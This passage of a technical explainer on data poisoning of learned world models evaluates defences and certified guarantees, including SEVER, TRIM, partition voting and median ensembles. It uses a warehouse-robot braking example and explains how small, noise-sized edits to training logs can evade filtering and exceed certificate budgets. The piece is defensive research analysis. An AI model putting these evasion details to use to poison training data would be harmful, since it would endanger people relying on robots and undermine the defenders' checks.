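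Unlearning also requires the defender to know which examples to remove. In the 100-point example, removing all ten altered points restores the expected slope of 1, but removing only five leaves about half the shift. If the warehouse company kept the pretrained model, it can more simply discard the fine-tuned version and train again on a log it trusts. This removes all of the poison, but also everything else the robot learned from the bad log.

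### The main figures

The table gives results against gradient matching only. Where a method has several settings, it shows one that kept accuracy fairly high.

| Defence | Data | Poisoned fraction | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Adaptive attack tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 45% → 2% | 95.0% → 80.7% | No |
| Training on made-to-order poison | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 90% → 0% | 92.0% → 88.3% | Yes |
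| EPIC, original test | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 45% → 2.3% | 95.0% → 92.5% | No |
| EPIC, retested in 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 75–100% → 5–10% | 95% → 88% | No |
| Friendly noise | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.5% | No |
| RandEigen | MNIST | Below 5% | 87.0% → 4.2% | 94.0% → 93.1% | Only in federated learning |
| SAGE | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 75–100% → 0–5% | 95% → 90% | No |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies allowed the attacker different pixel changes and trained for different lengths of time. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, attacks using the same poisoned datasets succeeded 25% of the time after 40 passes through the data and 45% after 200, so a defence tested only on short training runs may look better than it is.

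### Labels flip, numbers drift

An attack on a classifier has to push one image across a decision boundary. If the attacker can push 30% further than necessary, a defence that removes a third of the push stops the attack. The success rate then falls from 100% to zero, although two thirds of the poison's influence remains.

Numerical predictions have no such boundary. If a defence removes a third of the poison's effect on a predicted braking distance, two thirds of the error remains. The success rates in the table don't measure how much influence the poison kept, so even a rate of zero doesn't prove that a defence would protect a world model.

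A small remaining bias can also grow when a planner uses the model, because the planner feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next one. Suppose the model makes the same error b at every step, and the system multiplies an existing error by a factor a. After h steps, the error is

b(1 + a + a² + … + aʰ⁻¹).

With an error of 0.5 centimetres per step, this gives:

| Steps ahead | Errors fade (a = 0.8) | Errors persist (a = 1) | Errors grow (a = 1.2) |
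|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 3 | 1.2 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.8 cm |
| 6 | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 12 | 2.3 cm | 6.0 cm | 19.8 cm |

The middle column could represent a warehouse robot that needs twelve steps to stop. Random errors of about 0.5 centimetres per step would mostly cancel, typically adding up to only 1.7 centimetres. A model that underpredicts travel by about the same amount at every step would be wrong by 6 centimetres. If the planner brakes as late as it can while still predicting a 5-centimetre gap, the robot hits the shelf. The robot sees its true position at each step and can replan, but by the time the error is obvious, it is already braking as hard as it can.

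An attacker could cause this with small edits. If braking beside shelves makes up 5% of the log and the attacker can alter 10% of the records, they can change every one of those braking steps by half a centimetre, which is no more than the ordinary error. A flexible model would learn the full bias in those steps and predict normally everywhere else.

The third column is more like the case of a humanoid that has begun to tip over. In the SWAAP experiments, doubling the plan from three steps to six made the attack on humanoid-walk far more damaging. This arithmetic would suggest that result, but a longer plan changes more than how errors build up.

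### Would the same defences work on a world model?

Clipping is the easiest method to check. In the 100-point example, the length of each point's gradient is twice its residual, so limiting the length to 2 treats every residual above 1 as if it were 1. This is equivalent to Huber regression. The table gives the average fitted slope for a large dataset with the same proportions, where the true slope is 1.

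| Poison | No clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| One target in 100 shifted by 10 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Ten in 100 shifted by 1 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Ten in 100 placed exactly 1 from the true line | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Clipping nearly eliminates the crude attack, barely affects the second and makes the third worse, for much the same reason as TRIM does. Tightening the clipping limit hardly changes the results for the second and third attacks. The random noise in differentially private training wouldn't help much either, because it has no preferred direction and largely averages out over many steps.

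A more basic problem with training on made-to-order poison and adding noise to the inputs is that both assume the labels are right. An altered picture of a Labrador still shows a Labrador, so the defender can perturb the pixels and still train on the correct label. In a poisoned log the label is wrong, and perturbing the recorded state or action doesn't correct it. Adding random noise to the labels would make the fitted slope less precise without changing its average.

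EPIC looks for isolated gradients within each class, but a log of braking distances has no classes, and a target shifted by one standard deviation has a gradient in the middle of the clean ones. RandEigen doesn't need classes, and its guarantee limits the bias in each averaged gradient to some multiple of the natural spread among clean gradients. In the 100-point example, the attack biases the average by only a tenth of that spread, so the guarantee would rule out the attack only if the multiple were below 0.1.

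SAGE's approach might carry over best, since it doesn't require poison to be extreme. A company could check some log entries against footage from a ceiling camera and confirm that a few were altered. Those would help it find the others only if altered transitions resemble one another in some measurable way. They might, because SWAAP chooses them by a common rule and pushes them towards a common goal, but each state has 512 numbers, so they could still differ widely.

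No published test of any of these methods on a world model has been found from 2026 or earlier. The nearest evidence is the regression study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, in which Huber regression, SEVER and TRIM performed poorly overall against the stealthiest poison. SEVER screens for outlying gradients and is designed for both regression and classification, so it would be a natural first method to test on a poisoned log, with the discard rate set close to the true poisoned fraction.

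## Can any defence guarantee a limit on the damage?

Every defence so far has been tested only against particular attacks, and a new attack could do more damage. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget, such as 50 altered training examples, can do more than a stated amount of damage. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the defence, because the proof covers every attack the budget allows. However, existing certificates either cover far fewer altered records than SWAAP uses or set limits too loose to rule out an attack whose effects are hard to tell from noise.

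### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into parts, trained a separate classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or removing an example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. If the rule used the example's position in the file instead, inserting one record could move every later record into a different part.

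The certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose 70 of 101 classifiers call an image an otter and 31 call it a Labrador. If an attacker switches 19 votes from otter to Labrador, otter still wins 51 to 50, so the prediction is safe against any 19 additions or removals of training images. Each test image has its own certificate, which is larger when the vote is more one-sided.

An altered example counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one part and the new version may join another. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half the test images against more than 500 changes to the training set. On CIFAR-10 the figure was nine changes, which covers only four altered images, whereas the gradient-matching attacks in earlier sections typically altered 500. The method does better against attackers who can change only labels, because the defender can then assign examples to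 parts by their inputs alone, and each classifier can also learn from all the other inputs without their labels. This raised the figures to more than 600 flipped labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

### Taking the median

For numerical predictions, averaging the models would give no protection, because one corrupted model can move an average as far as the attacker likes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, take the median instead. Suppose there are T models, with T odd, and m of them give predictions within the limit the defender wants to guarantee. The median stays within the limit as long as the attacker corrupts no more than

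R = m − (T + 1)/2

of the models. If the warehouse company trains 101 models and 90 of them predict a braking distance of at least 38 centimetres, then R is 90 − 51 = 39. If all 101 do, R is 50, the highest possible value. An attacker who corrupts 51 models controls the median whatever the other 50 predict.

In the worst case, one poisoned record can corrupt a model, so 101 models can guarantee protection against at most 50 poisoned records. Hu and colleagues altered 500 of 5,000 records. Even the limit of 50 assumes that the company assigns records to parts by state and action, which the basic SWAAP attack does not change. The variant that keeps trajectories consistent also changes the starting state of the next record, which can move that record to a different part, so one altered state could corrupt up to three models.

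For the guarantee to cover 500 poisoned records, the company would need at least 1,001 models, each fine-tuned on about five records, and all of them would have to agree. Models fine-tuned on so little data would probably stay close to the pretrained one, so they would resist the poison mainly because they had learned little from the log.

An attack that exceeds the budget won't necessarily succeed, but the median is a poor defence against evenly spread poison. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 points like those in the 100-point example, with a tenth of the targets shifted by one standard deviation. Splitting it into 101 parts gives each model about 99 points, about ten of them poisoned. Each model's slope rises by 0.1 on average, and so does the median slope.

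Hammoudeh and Lowd can sometimes prove a larger R by showing that a model needs several bad records before its prediction crosses the limit. If each of the 101 models needs two, R rises from 50 to 101. They show this by retraining each model with each of its records left out in turn, so the proof covers only deletions. It works against an attacker who adds records, since deleting those restores the clean data, but not against one who overwrites existing ones.

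On house prices in Ames, Iowa, these defences could guarantee that about half of the test predictions would stay within 15% of the true price when an attacker changed up to 1% of the training data. For 30% of the predictions, the guarantee held for changes of up to 4%. The 4% guarantee required a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the median target of similar training examples and is usually less accurate. The ensembles also lose accuracy as the training data is split into smaller parts, and their peak accuracy fell by up to 28% with the largest number of parts tried.

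Voting also multiplies the work of planning. TD-MPC2's planner makes roughly 9,000 predictions before each action (512 candidates, three steps and six rounds), and with 101 models it would make more than 900,000. *COPA* (2022) avoids this extra work by applying partitioning to agents that learn a policy directly from recordings. It certifies both the action chosen in a given state and the total reward. The certificates for individual actions were much stronger on the Atari game Freeway than on Breakout or a highway-driving task.

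There may be little room to improve on voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Tolerating 500 poisoned records among 5,000 would then require a learner that needs only about ten clean examples. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. But it concerns attackers who can insert anything they like, and a defender who can assume that every edit is small might be able to prove a stronger guarantee.

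### Bounding every model that training could produce

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, let the defender set a budget of that kind, for example up to n targets per batch, each shifted by at most ν. Their method finds a range for every parameter that is sure to contain its final value under any allowed attack:

1. Start each range at the parameter's initial value, with zero width.
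2. For each batch, calculate the highest and lowest gradient that every example could contribute, given the current ranges and the allowed changes.
3. For each parameter separately, assume that the attacker has altered the n examples that would move it furthest.
4. Update both ends of the range accordingly.
5. After training, calculate the highest and lowest predictions that any parameters within the ranges could give.

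This usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and the defender doesn't have to change the training method unless the attacker can make unlimited changes, in which case the gradients need clipping. However, the ranges can become far too wide. In the 100-point example, suppose the attacker can shift any ten targets by up to 1, and each training step uses all the points and closes a tenth of the gap to the best fit.

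| Training steps | Largest change in slope an attack can cause | Limit the method gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 11.6 |

Real training lowers a slope that is too high and raises one that is too low. The range calculation loses this correction because it combines the highest current slope with the gradient for the lowest. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) attributes the same growth to the subtraction in each update and instead calculates exact bounds for one step at a time. With a single parameter, this would give the true limits in the table, but with many parameters it keeps only limited information between steps about which combinations of values can occur together.

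The test by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues that most resembles the warehouse robot used PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. They pretrained it on five driving videos and fine-tuned its last few layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, allowing for small shifts in up to 300 targets per batch. The guaranteed limit on the error rose with the number of shifted targets and depended strongly on the size of the shifts. In another test, they predicted household electricity use with a network that had one hidden layer of 50 units, and found that wider or deeper networks had looser guarantees. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Against flipped labels on MNIST, the method never beat partition voting, although the voting ensemble contained 3,000 models.

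*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach with tighter bounds from mixed-integer programming, which optimises over yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities together. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) put the attack, the whole training run and the final test into one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and the exact limit on damage. The certificate applies to one random seed, since it assumes a fixed starting point and order of examples.

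Finding an exact limit takes so much computation that the experiments used only linear models and between 80 and 320 training points, with an hour for each problem. On a toy classification task with 100 points, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. With six or more, it still gave a valid limit, but not necessarily the tightest one. This improves on earlier methods, which could guarantee only 0% accuracy on these datasets, but a world model can have millions of parameters.

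### Why trimming can have a proof and still fail

Robust statistics offers guarantees that don't require bounding every possible training run. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) proves that TORRENT, a method that uses essentially the same loop as TRIM, recovers the true linear model exactly, even if the attacker sees all the data before choosing which targets to change and by how much.

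The exact result is consistent with TRIM's failures because it assumes that the true relationship is linear and the clean targets contain no noise. Every clean point then lies exactly on the true line, so shifting a target by any amount moves it off the line. The proof also requires the poisoned fraction to be below 1 in 65, or about 1.5%, for normally distributed inputs. In the 100-point example, where every input is +1 or −1, it allows up to 29%, so without noise, trimming would find the correct slope with ten targets poisoned.

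With noise of standard deviation σ, the guarantee for the same method becomes roughly

error in the parameters ≤ Cσ,

where C is a constant that depends on the inputs. In the 100-point example, this version of the proof covers poisoned fractions below 1 in 17, so a tenth is already too many. Even at 5%, C is at least 6.8. The guarantee would therefore allow the slope to be wrong by 6.8, while shifting 5% of the targets by one standard deviation moves it by only 0.05.

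In the same paper's experiments, TORRENT's error went down as Bhatia and colleagues made the corrupted targets more extreme, because they became easier to find. An attacker who keeps every shift within the noise makes the bad points harder to find.

### Filtering by gradients

SEVER has a guarantee that does depend on the poisoned fraction, although it did poorly against stealthy poison in the regression study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. It trains the model as usual, calculates each example's gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the examples furthest from the average along that direction, retrains and repeats (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, *Sever*, 2018). RandEigen applies a similar filter to every batch.

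If the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and the poisoned fraction is p, SEVER finds parameters where the true gradient is no larger than about

Cσ√p.

C is again a constant, but its value isn't stated in the theorem. Unlike many older guarantees, this one doesn't get worse as the number of parameters grows. With a tenth of the data poisoned, √p is 0.32, so the limit is 0.32Cσ. In the 100-point example, σ is 1 and the error in the gradient equals the error in the slope (with the loss halved, as in the SEVER analysis). Even if C were only 1, the limit on the slope's error would be 0.32, three times the error the attack causes.

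The square root comes from how far an attacker can move the average without raising the variance much. If a fraction p of the gradients lie σ/√p from the average in the same direction, they add about σ² to the variance, which only doubles it, but they move the average by σ√p. The attack in the 100-point example changes the variance even less, so SEVER would have almost nothing to filter. Shifting ten targets by 1 raises the variance of the gradients by 9%, and placing them exactly 1 from the true line lowers it by 1%.

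In their own tests, Diakonikolas and colleagues used stronger poison. On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% poison, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on clean data. The error stayed fairly small even when they tuned the attack against SEVER. In the regression tests at this level of poisoning, SEVER removed about a fifth of the data over four rounds of filtering. Each round requires retraining the model and analysing a table of gradients. For 5,000 transitions and a million parameters, that table would have five billion entries unless the defender compressed it, as RandEigen does.

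SEVER's guarantee could be more useful for a world model than the one-dimensional example suggests. Suppose each of the 512 numbers in an encoded state has independent noise of standard deviation σ, and a model predicts the average state. A typical natural error then has a length of about 22.6σ, and SWAAP's penalty allows shifts that long. If they all pointed the same way, poisoning a tenth of the records would move the average by 2.26σ, about seven times √p·σ, and SEVER should easily detect them. But an attacker could make the shifts harder to detect by spreading them over many directions or using directions in which the clean data already vary a lot. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, and SEVER's guarantee depends on the largest variation.

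### A floor under every guarantee

No algorithm can guarantee zero error if the defender has only the poisoned data. Suppose a very large dataset is generated in the same way as the 100-point example, with a true slope of 1 and normal noise. An attacker who sees all the targets can change about a tenth of them so that the whole dataset has exactly the distribution of clean data with a slope of 1.25. The attacker mostly chooses points whose noise pulls the slope down and changes their targets to pull it up. The average edit is about 2.5 standard deviations, but it leaves no statistical trace in the dataset.

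An attacker could equally start from a true slope of 1.5 and make the data look as if it were 1.25. A defender who sees only the poisoned data can't tell which case occurred, so the safest estimate is 1.25, which could be too high or too low by 0.25. No training method can guarantee a smaller error against this attacker, however much data it uses. A trusted set of braking tests could distinguish the two cases, since 1,000 clean points would measure the slope to within about 0.03.
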